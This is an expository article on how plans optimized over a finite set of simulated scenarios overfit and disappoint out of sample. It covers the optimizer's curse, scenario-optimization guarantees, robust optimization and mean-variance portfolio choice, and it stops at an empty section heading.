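# Overfitting of optimized plans to a fixed set of scenarios

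## Why the best plan in a test usually disappoints afterwards

A plan that wins a test on simulated futures usually does worse in futures that the test left out. This happens when engineers tune the operating rules of a reservoir and when fund managers pick a portfolio based on past returns. In both cases, they compare many candidate plans on a finite set of possible futures, choose the one with the best score, and then use it in a future that was not in the set.

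A plan here is either a fixed set of decisions, such as the height of a dam, or a rule that turns observations into decisions, such as a formula that sets each week's water release based on the lake's current level. A scenario is one fully specified possible future, such as a single sequence of river flows or market returns, and a scenario ensemble is a finite collection of scenarios. A planner, which may be a person, a search algorithm or an AI system, proposes plans. A simulator runs each plan through the scenarios in the ensemble, and the plan with the best overall score is chosen.

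The search ensemble is the set of scenarios used to choose the best plan. A careful planner also sets aside a test ensemble, which is used only to judge the chosen plan. The plan's in-sample performance is how well it does on the search ensemble, and its out-of-sample performance is how well it does on scenarios the search did not use. When higher scores are better, the generalization gap is in-sample performance minus out-of-sample performance.

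Several fields discovered this gap separately. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of methods for making decisions from data, notes that statisticians call it overfitting, researchers who study optimization under random conditions have called it optimization bias, and decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse. It is still useful to distinguish the optimizer's curse, which concerns the winning plan's score, from overfitting, which concerns the plan's content. The curse affects even a planner who picks from a short list that someone else drew up. A flexible search, with many candidates, adjustable parameters or conditional branches to choose among, can overfit by building in features that help only on the scenarios in the search ensemble.

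### Robust decision making

Robust decision making is an established way of working with scenario ensembles. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, developed it for problems where the parties cannot agree on how likely each future is. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with analysis based on a single best-estimate future. Analysts simulate one or more proposed plans in many plausible futures, without needing agreed probabilities. They look for the conditions that separate the futures in which a plan meets its goals from those in which it misses them, revise the plan, and simulate it again. They want a plan that does acceptably in most of the futures, even if some other plan would do better in any one of them. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the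 purpose as better decisions rather than better predictions.

Testing plans against many scenarios instead of a single forecast protects against one wrong guess about the future. But the best plan's score still tends to be too high, because robustness is also measured on a finite sample. Suppose 100 plans would each meet their targets in 70 percent of all possible futures, and an analyst tests each plan on its own random set of 50 scenarios. The luckiest plan will, on average, meet its targets in about 85 percent of its 50 scenarios.

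Optimization methods designed to be cautious help, but only partly. Distributionally robust optimization picks the plan that performs best under the least favorable probability distribution in a set, rather than under the sampled distribution alone. According to *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* (2026), such models still disappoint out of sample on average, though they outperform classical stochastic programs. In that paper's newsvendor problem, where a seller must order stock before knowing demand, letting the set of distributions depend on the amount ordered reduced the disappointment but required more computation.

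### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The optimizer's curse* and showed that it occurs even when no individual estimate is biased. In their simplest example, an analyst evaluates three options, each truly worth zero. The analyst's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. But the analyst recommends the option with the highest estimate, which averages about 0.85, so the client gets about 0.85 less than expected on average.

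The expected disappointment grows with the number of options, but at a slowing rate. It is 0.56 standard deviations of the estimation error with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay that popularized the result, gives a figure of around 2 for thirty. An analyst whose estimates are typically off by $10 million should therefore expect a choice among three equally good options to fall $8.5 million short of its estimated value.

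The general proof takes a few lines, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out. Call the option with the highest estimate the winner, and the option with the highest true value the best. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the best option, or it would not have won. The winner's true value is at most the true value of the best option. It follows that

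winner's estimate − winner's true value ≥ best option's estimate − best option's true value.

The right-hand side averages zero because the estimates are unbiased and which option is best does not depend on the errors in the estimates. The left-hand side therefore averages zero or more. This argument does not require normal distributions or independent errors. Those assumptions affect only the size of the effect.

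Disappointment is close to its worst when three options have equal true value, because luck alone decides which one scores best. When true differences are large compared with the errors, the best option tends to win on merit and the disappointment shrinks. Smith and Winkler showed this in 2006 by setting the three true values at −Δ, 0 and +Δ, but their disappointment figures were too low. They traced the mistake to their simulation and published new values in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). At Δ = 1, the correction raised the figure from 0.22 to 0.54, so disappointment shrinks more slowly than the 2006 article suggested.

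| Spacing Δ between true values | Expected disappointment (corrected) | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The disappointment is also smaller when the options share errors. In Smith and Winkler's illustration, two options have equal value, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, the analyst picks an overestimated option 75 percent of the time. If the errors always move together, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the winner's estimate is right on average. Planners normally run every candidate on the same scenarios, so their candidates share some errors too. An unusually wet set of river flows makes all the reservoir plans look better, so luck has less influence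 on which one wins. A plan can still win through luck that the others don't share, such as a release rule that happens to suit the timing of two particular floods.

### The Bayesian correction

In practice, candidate plans differ in quality. Suppose the true values of 100 plans vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and their scores on the search ensemble carry independent errors with the same standard deviation. The variances add to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score averages about 3.5. Its true value averages only about 1.8, because half of the variance in the scores comes from error.

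Half of the winning score is luck because quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores. Very good plans are rare, so a score of 3.5 comes much more often from a fairly good plan with a lucky draw than from an excellent plan with an unlucky one. A score is unbiased if its errors average to zero for a plan of given quality, but the planner knows only the score and has to infer the quality from it.

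Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism", is to combine each score with a prior, a statement of how the true values of such plans are spread before anyone has tested them. With normal distributions Bayes' rule gives

corrected estimate = m + α × (score − m), where α = s² / (s² + e²).

Here m is the average true value of plans of this kind, s is the standard deviation of their true values, and e is the standard deviation of the error in the score. In the example, m is 0 and s and e are both 1, so α is one half, and a score of 3.5 becomes an estimate of about 1.8. A planner who picks the plan with the highest corrected estimate should expect no disappointment on average if the prior is right.

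When all the plans share the same prior and the same error, the correction multiplies every score by the same α and adds the same constant, so the ranking stays the same and the winner gets a lower estimate. Unequal errors can change the ranking. Suppose plan A scores 2.4 with an error of 1, and plan B scores 5.0 with an error of 3. The correction halves A's score to 1.2. For B, α is 1/(1 + 9), or one tenth, so its estimate falls to 0.5. Plan A is therefore the better choice, even though its raw score was less than half of B's.

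A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* makes the same point with boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. Nine others hold 45 coins each, but each label is 45 plus the difference between two random numbers of up to 20. In the commenter's draw, these nine labels ranged from 36 to 60. Anyone who trusts the highest label takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins, five fewer than the accurately labeled box holds. Scenario ensembles often produce similarly unequal errors. A plan's average is less reliable when its results vary widely between scenarios, so a search on raw averages favors erratic plans.

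The weak point of the correction is the prior. Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from, and the answer affects the result a good deal. If the planner in the example wrongly believes that true values have a standard deviation of 2, α rises to 0.8 and the corrected estimate is 2.8, still one unit above the truth. The planner can partly check the prior against the scores. Their variance is about 2, and the planner can estimate how much of that is sampling error from the scatter of each plan's results across scenarios. If sampling error accounts for 1, the remaining 1 reflects real differences between plans. This works reasonably well with 100 similar candidates. For a handful of unlike plans, or a single radical proposal with no similar plans to compare, the prior is mostly judgment.

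### An inflated score and a worse choice

Overestimating the winning plan's score is a different problem from choosing the wrong plan, though people often confuse the two. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses this difference in a 2026 blog post called *The optimizer's curse*. He says the optimizer is not necessarily making bad decisions, but a naive estimate of their value will be too optimistic.

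In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) express the distinction as an identity. They study companies that test several versions of a web page or an offer on random groups of customers and adopt the version with the best average, which is the same problem with customers in place of scenarios. The difference between the winner's estimate and its true value equals the difference between that estimate and the true value of the best available option, plus the loss from not having picked the best option. They call that loss regret. In planning, regret more often means a plan's shortfall within a single scenario, measured against the best plan for that scenario.

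Among the 100 plans, the error in the winner's score is larger than the loss from choosing the wrong plan. The best plan is truly worth about 2.5 on average, while the winner scores 3.5 but is worth only 1.8. The score is therefore about double the winner's true value and about 1.0 above the value of any available plan. Choosing the winner instead of the best plan loses 0.7. A plan picked at random would be worth zero on average, so the test still captures roughly 70 percent of what a perfect judge could have obtained. No correction of the scores would have led to a better pick, because they are all equally noisy.

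Berman and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. Whenever the options truly differed, taking the one with the highest raw average was the best way to keep the loss from a wrong choice small. The best way to predict how well the chosen option would perform depended on how far apart the options were. When they were similar, the best method was cross-fitting, which chooses on one part of the data, estimates on the other, and then swaps the two. When they were far apart, the raw average was good enough. The best method differs between the two tasks because choosing well requires all the data, while an unbiased estimate requires data that played no part in the choice. A planner who moves scenarios from the search ensemble to the test ensemble therefore gets a more believable score but a slightly worse plan.

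Even when the test picks the best candidate, an inflated score can lead to a bad decision if someone compares that plan with something outside the test, such as the cost of building it or a plan already in operation. A water agency that replaces a working rule because a new one promises a gain of 3.5 may find that the real gain of 1.8 does not cover the cost of the change. However, Berman and colleagues point out that the usual corrections for this bias make the estimate more variable, sometimes so much that a manager can no longer tell with confidence whether the new version beats the old.

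### Three causes of failure outside the ensemble

The curse applies to errors in the scores from any source. A plan chosen in simulation may perform worse afterwards for three different reasons, and a test ensemble reliably detects only one of them.

The first is luck in the sampled scenarios. Another plan might have won if the scenario generator, meaning the model or data source that supplies the scenarios, had produced a different set. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) calls this "the luck of the draw" and adds that the chance of an out-of-sample result worse than the in-sample one does not vanish as the sample grows, although a larger sample generally makes the shortfall smaller. Fresh scenarios from the same generator detect this kind of failure directly. Because they were not used to choose the plan, the winner's average on them is an unbiased estimate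 of its performance under that generator. In the example with 100 plans, the winner's average would fall from 3.5 to about 1.8 on a large test ensemble. If the planner tries several finalists on the test ensemble and keeps the best, that plan's average is no longer an unbiased estimate, because the test scenarios were used to choose it.

Simulator error, a difference between the simulated system and the real one, is harder to see, and a search can exploit it without anyone intending to. For example, if a reservoir simulator understates evaporation from a full lake, plans that keep the lake full will look better than they are, and a search through thousands of candidates will tend to pick one of them. Testing the winner on new river flows does not reveal the error, because the flows pass through the same faulty equations and the winner scores just as well as before. If the 100 plans were tested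 on unlimited scenarios, so that no sampling luck was left, and the errors of standard deviation 1 came from the simulator instead, the winner would still score 3.5 and still be worth 1.8, but it would now score 3.5 again on fresh scenarios. A Bayesian correction that estimates the size of the error from the scatter across scenarios would also miss the problem.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves that an optimized treatment can appear to perform comparably to the true optimum and in reality achieve nothing. In the case it constructs, the model predicts historical outcomes almost perfectly, the historical treatments were randomly assigned, and the analyst uses separate parts of the sample to choose the treatment and to evaluate it. High average accuracy does not prevent the failure, because the optimizer moves decisions away from the historical pattern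 and into a region where the model is wrong. The case is a worst case and does not show how often real models fail so completely, but it does show that splitting the data cannot rule the failure out.

Planners can expose some simulator errors by varying uncertain quantities across the scenarios. If they vary the evaporation rate, for example, a plan that depends on low evaporation will do badly in some of the runs. This only works for errors that somebody has thought of. To detect the rest, planners need a second simulator that a different team has built on different assumptions, or measurements from the real system.

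The remaining possibility is that the simulator is sound but the real future is unlike anything the generator produces. A generator fitted to fifty years of river flows may never produce a twelve-year drought. The simulator could compute how the plan would fail in such a drought, but fresh draws from the generator will not include one. A plan that nobody optimized can fail in this way too, but optimization may add to the danger. Reserve storage for a twelve-year drought costs money in every scenario of the ensemble and helps in none, so a search that takes cost into account will tend to remove it.

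Further tests can partly separate these causes. If the winner's performance drops on fresh scenarios from the same generator, sampling luck explains at least part of the drop. If its performance holds on fresh scenarios but drops when a different simulator runs the same scenarios, the plan probably depends on an error in one of the two models. If the plan passes both tests but fails on scenarios from another source, such as flows reconstructed from tree rings or a drought that an analyst writes by hand, the original generator was too narrow.

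## How many sampled futures a searched plan needs

The simplest case is a test that each plan either passes or fails. Suppose a plan fails in more than 5 percent of all futures, and a planner runs it on 100 independently drawn scenarios. The probability that it passes all 100 is below 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. A single plan that passes is therefore probably good. A search weakens this evidence because it gives many bad plans a chance to pass by luck. If the planner tries 1,000 plans that each fail in just over 5 percent of futures, about six of them could pass.

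### Counting the candidate plans

Let M be the number of candidate plans, N the number of scenarios and e the highest failure rate the planner will accept. The planner must fix the list of candidates before drawing the scenarios. Any one plan with a failure rate above e passes all N scenarios with probability at most (1 − e)^N. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

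chance that any plan with a failure rate above e passes all N scenarios ≤ M(1 − e)^N.

This holds even though the plans face the same scenarios and tend to pass or fail together. It also holds for any search method, because it covers every plan on the list at once. To be 99 percent confident that a plan with a perfect score fails in at most a share e of futures, the planner sets the right-hand side to 0.01 and solves for N:

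N ≥ ln(100M) / (−ln(1 − e)).

| Candidate plans | Scenarios needed, e = 5% | Scenarios needed, e = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 459 |
| 1,000 | 225 | 1,146 |
| 1 million | 360 | 1,833 |
| 2^100 (100 free bits) | 1,442 | 7,355 |
| 2^10,000 (10,000 free bits) | about 135,000 | about 690,000 |

N grows only with the logarithm of M, so a million plans need just four times as many scenarios as one plan, and a long list of simple plans is not much of a problem. Flexible plans need more scenarios because their descriptions contain more free bits, or yes-or-no choices. Each free bit doubles the number of possible plans and adds about 13.5 scenarios to the requirement at e = 5 percent. A rule with about 300 adjustable numbers, each stored in 32 bits, has roughly 10,000 free bits. 1,000 scenarios are enough for only about 67 free bits, or two such numbers.

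These counts are sufficient but often larger than necessary, because the sum treats two nearly identical plans as two separate chances of a lucky pass, although they will almost always pass or fail together. A rule with 300 adjustable numbers may do well after a search on 1,000 scenarios, even though the bound can't guarantee it.

Planners also rarely require a plan to pass every scenario. If they rank plans by the share of scenarios passed, Hoeffding's inequality replaces (1 − e)^N with exp(−2Nt²), where t is the amount by which a plan's share in the ensemble overstates its true share. With a million plans, it takes about 3,700 scenarios to be 99 percent confident that no plan's share is overstated by more than 5 percentage points, ten times the number needed when the winning plan passes every scenario.

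### A plan that memorizes its scenarios

In the extreme case, a plan passes every scenario because it identifies which one is occurring and prescribes a schedule made for it. Suppose a planner has 1,000 sequences of weekly river flows, each 50 years long, and no two begin with the same flow. For each sequence, an optimizer uses all 50 years of flows to find the best schedule of reservoir releases. Assume that every sequence has some schedule that meets the targets. The plan is then a table with 1,000 rows. An operator measures the first week's flow, finds the matching row and follows its schedule for the next 50 years.

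This plan uses only information the operator would have at the time, so it is a legitimate rule for turning observations into decisions. It passes all 1,000 scenarios. But the real river's flow will almost certainly match none of the table's rows, and the operator will then need a default instruction. That default could be to keep following the existing rules or to empty the lake. The plan gets the same perfect score with either default, so the score doesn't measure how well it would do in other futures.

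Adding scenarios to the search doesn't help if the table can grow with them. A 50-year schedule contains about 2,600 weekly releases. If each release can take one of 16 levels, one row uses 10,400 bits, and the bound requires about 140,000 more scenarios for each row. Each new scenario adds a row, so the shortfall grows. Limiting the plan's size prevents this, because a plan of fixed size can't store a separate schedule for every scenario once there are enough of them.

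Real searches are more likely to produce partial versions of the table. An optimizer might find a threshold for the March lake level that happens to separate two severe droughts in the ensemble from all the other years. The threshold would look like a sensible operating rule, and planners would have to test it on new scenarios to find out whether it is one.

### The scenario theorem

Counting plans does not work directly when a decision is continuous, such as the height of a dam, because it can take infinitely many values. For some problems, the number of decision variables can replace the count. In *Uncertain convex programs*, Calafiore and Campi (2005) studied engineering problems whose constraints depend on an uncertain quantity. In the scenario approach they helped found, a designer draws N values of that quantity and looks for the best plan that satisfies the constraints for all N.

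The problem has to be convex. This means that a blend of any two acceptable plans is also acceptable, and that the blend costs no more than the corresponding average of the two costs. For such problems with d decision variables, Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that

chance that the chosen plan's failure rate exceeds e ≤ Σ (from i = 0 to d − 1) C(N, i) × e^i × (1 − e)^(N − i).

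Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. The sum equals the chance of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability e. The designer does not need to know the distribution of the scenarios, as long as they are drawn independently from the distribution that defines the failure rate.

The theorem works because only a few scenarios determine the chosen plan. A support constraint is one whose removal would change that plan, and a convex problem with d variables has at most d of them. With two variables, for example, the best plan is often at a corner where two constraints meet, and the designer could delete all the other scenarios without changing it.

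The same fact also bounds the expected failure rate. Suppose we draw N + 1 scenarios and set one aside at random. The plan chosen on the remaining N can fail in that scenario only if including it would have changed the plan. At most d of the N + 1 scenarios have this property, and each is equally likely to be the one set aside, so the expected failure rate is at most d/(N + 1).

With 1,000 scenarios and 10 decision variables, the expected failure rate is at most 1.0 percent, and the binomial formula gives a one in a hundred chance that the rate exceeds about 1.9 percent. With 200 variables, the expected rate can be as high as 20 percent, even though the plan passed every scenario in the search. Campi and Garatti showed that the formula gives the exact distribution of the failure rate, rather than just a limit, in problems that always have exactly as many support constraints as decision variables.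 In such problems, a plan with 200 variables would fail in a fifth of new scenarios on average.

Convex problems need far fewer scenarios. For a convex problem with 10 variables, Campi and Garatti calculated that 581 scenarios are enough to keep the plan's failure rate at or below 5 percent, with a one-in-100,000 chance of error. If each variable were a 32-bit number and the designer used a bound based on the number of possible plans, the requirement would be about 4,550 scenarios.

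Calafiore (2016), in *Foundations and Recent Developments in Scenario Optimization*, gives a simpler and more cautious rule, N ≥ (2/e)(ln(1/b) + d), where b is the chance of error. It requires 861 scenarios for the same case. Reducing b from one in 100,000 to one in 10 billion adds only about 460 scenarios, while halving the acceptable failure rate doubles the total.

A designer can also get a cheaper plan by dropping some of the scenarios that make it expensive, but this weakens the guarantee. According to Calafiore's figures for five variables, a designer with 1,000 scenarios can discard up to 32 (3.2 percent) and still keep the failure rate below 10 percent, with a one-in-a-billion chance of error. With 10,000 scenarios, the designer can discard a larger share, 735 (7.35 percent), under the same guarantee.

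### Problems that are not convex

Yes-or-no construction decisions and most rules with thresholds make a problem non-convex, so the number of support constraints can exceed the number of variables. *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making* (Campi, Garatti and Ramponi, 2018) gives an example with six support constraints, where removing any one of them allows a better plan. In general, nobody can put a useful limit on the number of support constraints before solving the problem.

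Their solution is to calculate the guarantee after the search has produced a plan. The analyst looks for a smaller set of scenarios that would have led the same procedure to the same plan. One way is to remove the scenarios one at a time, repeat the search after each removal, and leave out every scenario whose removal doesn't change the plan. With 1,000 scenarios and a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee is wrong, a plan that depends on 6 of them fails in at most 5.4 percent of futures. If it depends on 11, the limit rises to 7.7 percent. If it depends on all 1,000, as the memorizing table does, the limit is 100 percent.

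This method can require as many extra searches as there are scenarios, which is impractical if one search takes a week. The important scenarios are also harder to spot than in convex problems, according to *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026). In a convex problem they are often just the ones that the chosen plan barely passes, but in a non-convex problem a scenario that the plan passes easily may still matter, for example because it ruled out a plan that otherwise scored better.

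Advance guarantees need some other restriction on the problem. *Scenario approach for minmax optimization with emphasis on the nonconvex case* (2019) uses covering numbers, which count the small regions needed to cover all the possibilities. The guarantees tend to be tighter when small changes have small effects, because a modest number of points can then represent the rest. This effectively restores the finite count of plans, with near-duplicates merged.

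### Why the best sample average is optimistic

Many planners minimize average cost instead of requiring a pass. Sample average approximation replaces the true expected cost, which nobody can compute, with the average over the search ensemble. Optimism then means that the winning plan's average cost over that ensemble is lower than its true expected cost.

The optimizer's curse applies here too. Each plan's average is unbiased, but the lowest average is never higher than that of the truly best plan, so

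expected value of the lowest sample average ≤ lowest true expected cost.

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, because the minimum of a list of numbers is a concave function of the list. The average value of a concave function is at most its value at the average input.

The bias is easy to calculate for a seller who chooses a stock level and pays the square of the difference between stock and demand. The best stock level is average demand, and its expected cost is the variance of demand, v. With N sampled demands, the seller chooses the sample average, which costs v(1 − 1/N) on average on the sample and v(1 + 1/N) on new demands. With ten scenarios, the seller expects to pay 0.9v but pays 1.1v on average. Half of that gap arises because the cost on the sample is below v, and half because the sample average differs from true average demand.

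*Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* credits the general result to Mak, Morton and Wood (1999), who also showed how to estimate how far a chosen plan falls short of the best possible one. The analyst draws several fresh batches of scenarios. For each batch, the analyst computes the chosen plan's average cost, then reruns the optimization to find the lowest average cost any plan achieves on that batch. The estimated shortfall is the difference between these two costs, averaged over the batches.

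Suppose the chosen plan costs 105 on average across 20 batches, and the best plan for each batch costs 98 on average. The estimated shortfall is 7, which is more likely to be too high than too low because each batch's best plan benefits from luck on that batch. The analyst adds a margin for the variation between batches to get an upper confidence limit. The method requires solving each batch properly, because if a rough search misses the best plan for a batch, the comparison cost is too high and the shortfall looks smaller than it is.

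The number of scenarios an average needs depends on more than the number of variables. Jiang and Pananjady (2026), in *Instance-optimal stochastic convex optimization*, simulated a convex problem with only two variables, where noise affected both the slope and the curvature of the cost function. They used a standard method that adjusts the plan after each scenario and averages the successive plans. Its errors began to match large-sample theory only after about a million scenarios. They also show that sample average approximation can do arbitrarily badly at realistic sample sizes. A method they designed to reduce the noise did far better with the same number of scenarios, so part of the difficulty came from the algorithms.

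### Adaptive plans outside the modeled range

Robust optimization usually replaces the list of scenarios with a continuous range of futures, called an uncertainty set, and requires the plan to work everywhere in it. In adaptive robust optimization, some decisions can depend on what happens. Within the set, an adaptive plan is always at least as good as a fixed one, because its decisions don't have to use the new information. In *Overfitting in Adaptive Robust Optimization*, Zhu and Bertsimas (2025) argue that this flexibility can make plans brittle outside the set.

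One example divides renewable power between two uses in each of two periods. The forecast is 2 units per period. The actual supply may differ from the forecast by up to 1 unit in either period, but the two deviations together may not exceed 1 unit. Each unit delivered earns 1, and each unit bought from the grid to cover a shortfall costs 100. The best fixed plan delivers 1 unit per period and earns 2 in total. In each period, the best adaptive plan gives the first use 1 unit and the second use 1 + u, where u is that period's deviation from the forecast. This plan earns at least 3 in total, whatever the allowed deviations.

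If supply falls short by more than 1 unit, this rule assigns a negative amount of power to the second use, which is physically impossible. The fixed plan can't fail this way because its deliveries don't depend on u. Zhu and Bertsimas repair the adaptive plan by requiring non-negative deliveries over a wider set of deviations, up to 2 units, and leaving the other constraints unchanged. Each use then gets 1 + u/2, and the guaranteed total is still 3.

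The repair sacrifices no power in this case because both rules deliver the same total for every value of u. They differ only in which use absorbs a shortage, which doesn't affect any score in the original set. The search therefore had no basis for choosing between them, just as it had no basis for choosing the default instruction in the memorizing table. The example is a small illustration in a workshop paper, so it shows how the failure can happen but not how common it is or how easily it can be fixed in large planning problems.

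### Remedies built into the optimization

Zhu and Bertsimas describe their repair as regularization, which means restricting or penalizing flexibility so that a plan cannot fit its search data too closely. A stricter guarantee shrinks the adaptive coefficients, which set how strongly decisions respond to events. In the limit, the plan stops adapting. A planner who wants both flexibility and safety can apply the strict guarantee only to constraints whose violation would be catastrophic or impossible.

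Distributionally robust optimization, which prepares for the least favorable distribution in a set, can have a similar effect. A common version includes every distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the sampled one. This distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Fonseca and Junca (2025), in *Scenario-based Regularization*, explain that for a small radius the method behaves like minimizing

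average cost + radius × sensitivity of the cost to small changes in the scenarios.

This penalizes a plan that does well only if the flood arrives in exactly the week it did in the ensemble. But a penalty based on tiny changes could miss a lookup table that allows for small measurement errors, because the table's decisions stay the same until the flow no longer matches any row. The radius would have to be large enough to reach those unmatched flows.

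The radius is difficult to choose. If the set must contain the true distribution with high confidence, the radius shrinks very slowly as scenarios are added, especially when many quantities are uncertain. The rates in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* imply that halving the radius with ten uncertain quantities takes roughly 1,000 times as many scenarios. Smaller sets can still give valid guarantees for the chosen plan's cost, but those guarantees typically require a limit on how complex the plans can be, so flexible plans remain a problem.

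There is a strong theoretical case for distributionally robust optimization under certain conditions. In *A Pareto Dominance Principle for Data-Driven Optimization*, Sutter, Van Parys and Kuhn (2024) consider methods for which the probability that a plan's true cost exceeds its predicted cost falls at a required rate as data accumulate. They prove that a form of distributionally robust optimization predicts the lowest cost among these methods. The result covers non-convex problems and some kinds of dependent data, but it assumes that the true distribution belongs to a family the planner has specified in advance.

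The details of the set also affect what kind of protection the planner gets. In an example by Fonseca and Junca, two versions of the Wasserstein distance produced plans with similar average costs, but one had much larger extreme losses. In some problems, the robust method reduces to ordinary sample averaging and adds no protection. Fonseca and Junca propose penalizing sensitivity at scenarios the planner selects, which may include past crises.

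In *ROBIST*, Starreveld, Jin and colleagues (2024) instead use separate scenarios to search for a plan and to test it. Their algorithm, for convex problems, optimizes a plan over a small set of scenarios and checks it on a larger training set. If the plan fails too often, the algorithm usually adds one of the failed scenarios to the small set. If the plan looks too cautious, the algorithm usually removes a scenario from it. The algorithm then uses a second group of scenarios to select one of the plans produced along the way, and a third group, which played no part in the search or the selection, to measure how often the selected plan passes.

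In one worked example, 300 scenarios are split into three groups of 100, and the plan must satisfy its constraint with at least 90 percent probability. The first plan has a value of 2.0 but passes only 87 of the 100 training scenarios, which the algorithm adjusts to a pass rate of 78 percent to allow for sampling error. Adding one failed scenario produces a plan with a value of 1.4 that passes 97. After 100 rounds, the selected plan has a value of 1.37 and a certified pass rate of 93 percent.

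The final test needs no more scenarios for a flexible plan than for a simple one, because it checks only one plan (M = 1 in the earlier bound). About 90 fresh scenarios without a failure give the same assurance at e = 5 percent as 135,000 search scenarios do for a plan with 10,000 free bits. The memorizing table would almost certainly fail this test if its default instruction were bad. If a plan fails, the planner still has to find a better one.

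Starreveld and colleagues compared ROBIST with an older method whose data requirements grow rapidly with the number of uncertain quantities. On a test problem with five uncertain quantities, ROBIST used 1,000 scenarios and took about 3 seconds, while the older method used a million scenarios and took 200 seconds. ROBIST also found plans with slightly higher value, but its certificates are approximate when test groups are small. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* describes a related procedure that alternates between designing a plan on one sample and testing it on another. Using fewer design scenarios reduces the computation in each round but increases the expected number of rounds.

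### Independent draws from the distribution that matters

Nearly all of these guarantees assume that the scenarios are drawn independently from the distribution that will produce the real future. Even independence often fails. A planner who cuts 50 years of river records into overlapping ten-year windows gets 41 scenarios, but neighboring windows share nine years of data. The 41 windows contain much less information than 41 independent decades would, so a formula with N = 41 would give too strong a guarantee.

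The plan itself may also change the distribution of the uncertain quantities. A new flood barrier, for example, can encourage people to build behind it, which makes later floods more costly. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) studies problems of this kind. Its guarantee for a sampled plan applies to the distribution under a decision already in place, and adopting the new plan may change that distribution.

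Deep uncertainty, where the parties cannot agree on how likely the different futures are, undermines the assumption more completely. Analysts can still sample scenarios evenly across a range of temperatures and demands, and Campi and Garatti allow the probabilities to represent the relative importance of different cases instead of their likelihood. The theorem still holds with such weights, but a failure rate of 5 percent then means failure in 5 percent of the weighted range, which may be very different from the plan's chance of failing.

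Suppose a tenth of the sampled scenarios are dry, and a plan fails in half of those and in no others. Its failure rate in the ensemble is 5 percent. If the real probability of a dry future is 60 percent, and dry futures are otherwise like the sampled dry scenarios, the plan's real failure rate is 30 percent. Sampling more scenarios from the same generator would not correct the 5 percent estimate.

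Planners could guard against wrong weights by setting a limit on how wrong they might be. If no group of futures is more than six times as likely in reality as in the generator, a failure rate of e in the ensemble means at most 6e in reality. Keeping the real rate below 5 percent then requires e to be below about 0.8 percent, which raises the number of scenarios needed for a million candidate plans from 360 to about 2,200. Under deep uncertainty, though, the parties may not agree on the factor of six either, and no factor covers a future that the generator never produces.

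## Investment portfolios chosen on past returns

An investor who chooses a portfolio using ten years of monthly returns treats each past month as a possible future month. This gives only 120 scenarios, and the investor cannot get more on demand. Finance is still a good field for measuring the generalization gap, because later returns show how each chosen portfolio performed.

### How estimates become weights

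The standard method is mean-variance optimization, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952. It looks for a high average return and a low variance, a measure of how widely returns swing. The inputs are each asset's average return above a safe interest rate and a covariance matrix, which records how much each asset varies and how closely the assets move together. The investor maximizes

average return − (g/2) × variance,

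where g is the investor's dislike of risk. The solution is

weights proportional to (inverse of the covariance matrix) × (list of average returns),

rescaled to add up to 100 percent. A negative weight is a short sale, in which the investor borrows an asset, sells it and has to buy it back later. Nobody knows the true averages and covariances, so the simplest version of the method uses the values from past data as if they were exact.

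DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, show what a small error can do. Two assets each have a true average return of 8 percent a year and a volatility, or standard deviation, of 20 percent. Their correlation is 0.99. The assets are equally good, so the best split is half and half. Suppose the investor estimates 9 percent for the first asset and gets everything else right. Because the volatilities are equal, each weight is proportional to the asset's own estimated return minus the correlation times the other asset's:

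first asset: 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08

second asset: 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91

These add up to 0.17, and dividing each by that sum gives weights of 635 percent and −535 percent. The two assets move almost in step, so buying the first and shorting the second appears to earn 1 percent a year with a volatility of only 2.8 percent. The optimizer therefore makes this trade very large. If the correlation were zero, the same error would move the weights only to 53 and 47 percent.

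Investors often compare portfolios by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the safe rate divided by volatility. The investor in the example expects a return of 14.4 percent and a Sharpe ratio of 0.55, but the portfolio actually returns 8 percent with a volatility of 26 percent, for a ratio of 0.31. Equal weights would have given 0.40, so the optimization produced a worse portfolio and overstated its performance. With ten years of data, the estimated gap between two such assets is wrong by a percentage point or more about a quarter of the time.

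The same thing happens with many assets. Because an asset's weight rises with its estimated return, the optimizer tends to buy assets whose returns the sample overstates and short those whose returns the sample understates. It also favors combinations whose returns happened to vary little in the sample. With 25 assets, there are 25 average returns and 325 variances and covariances to estimate, or 350 numbers in total. With 50 assets, there are 1,325.

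### Fourteen models against equal weights

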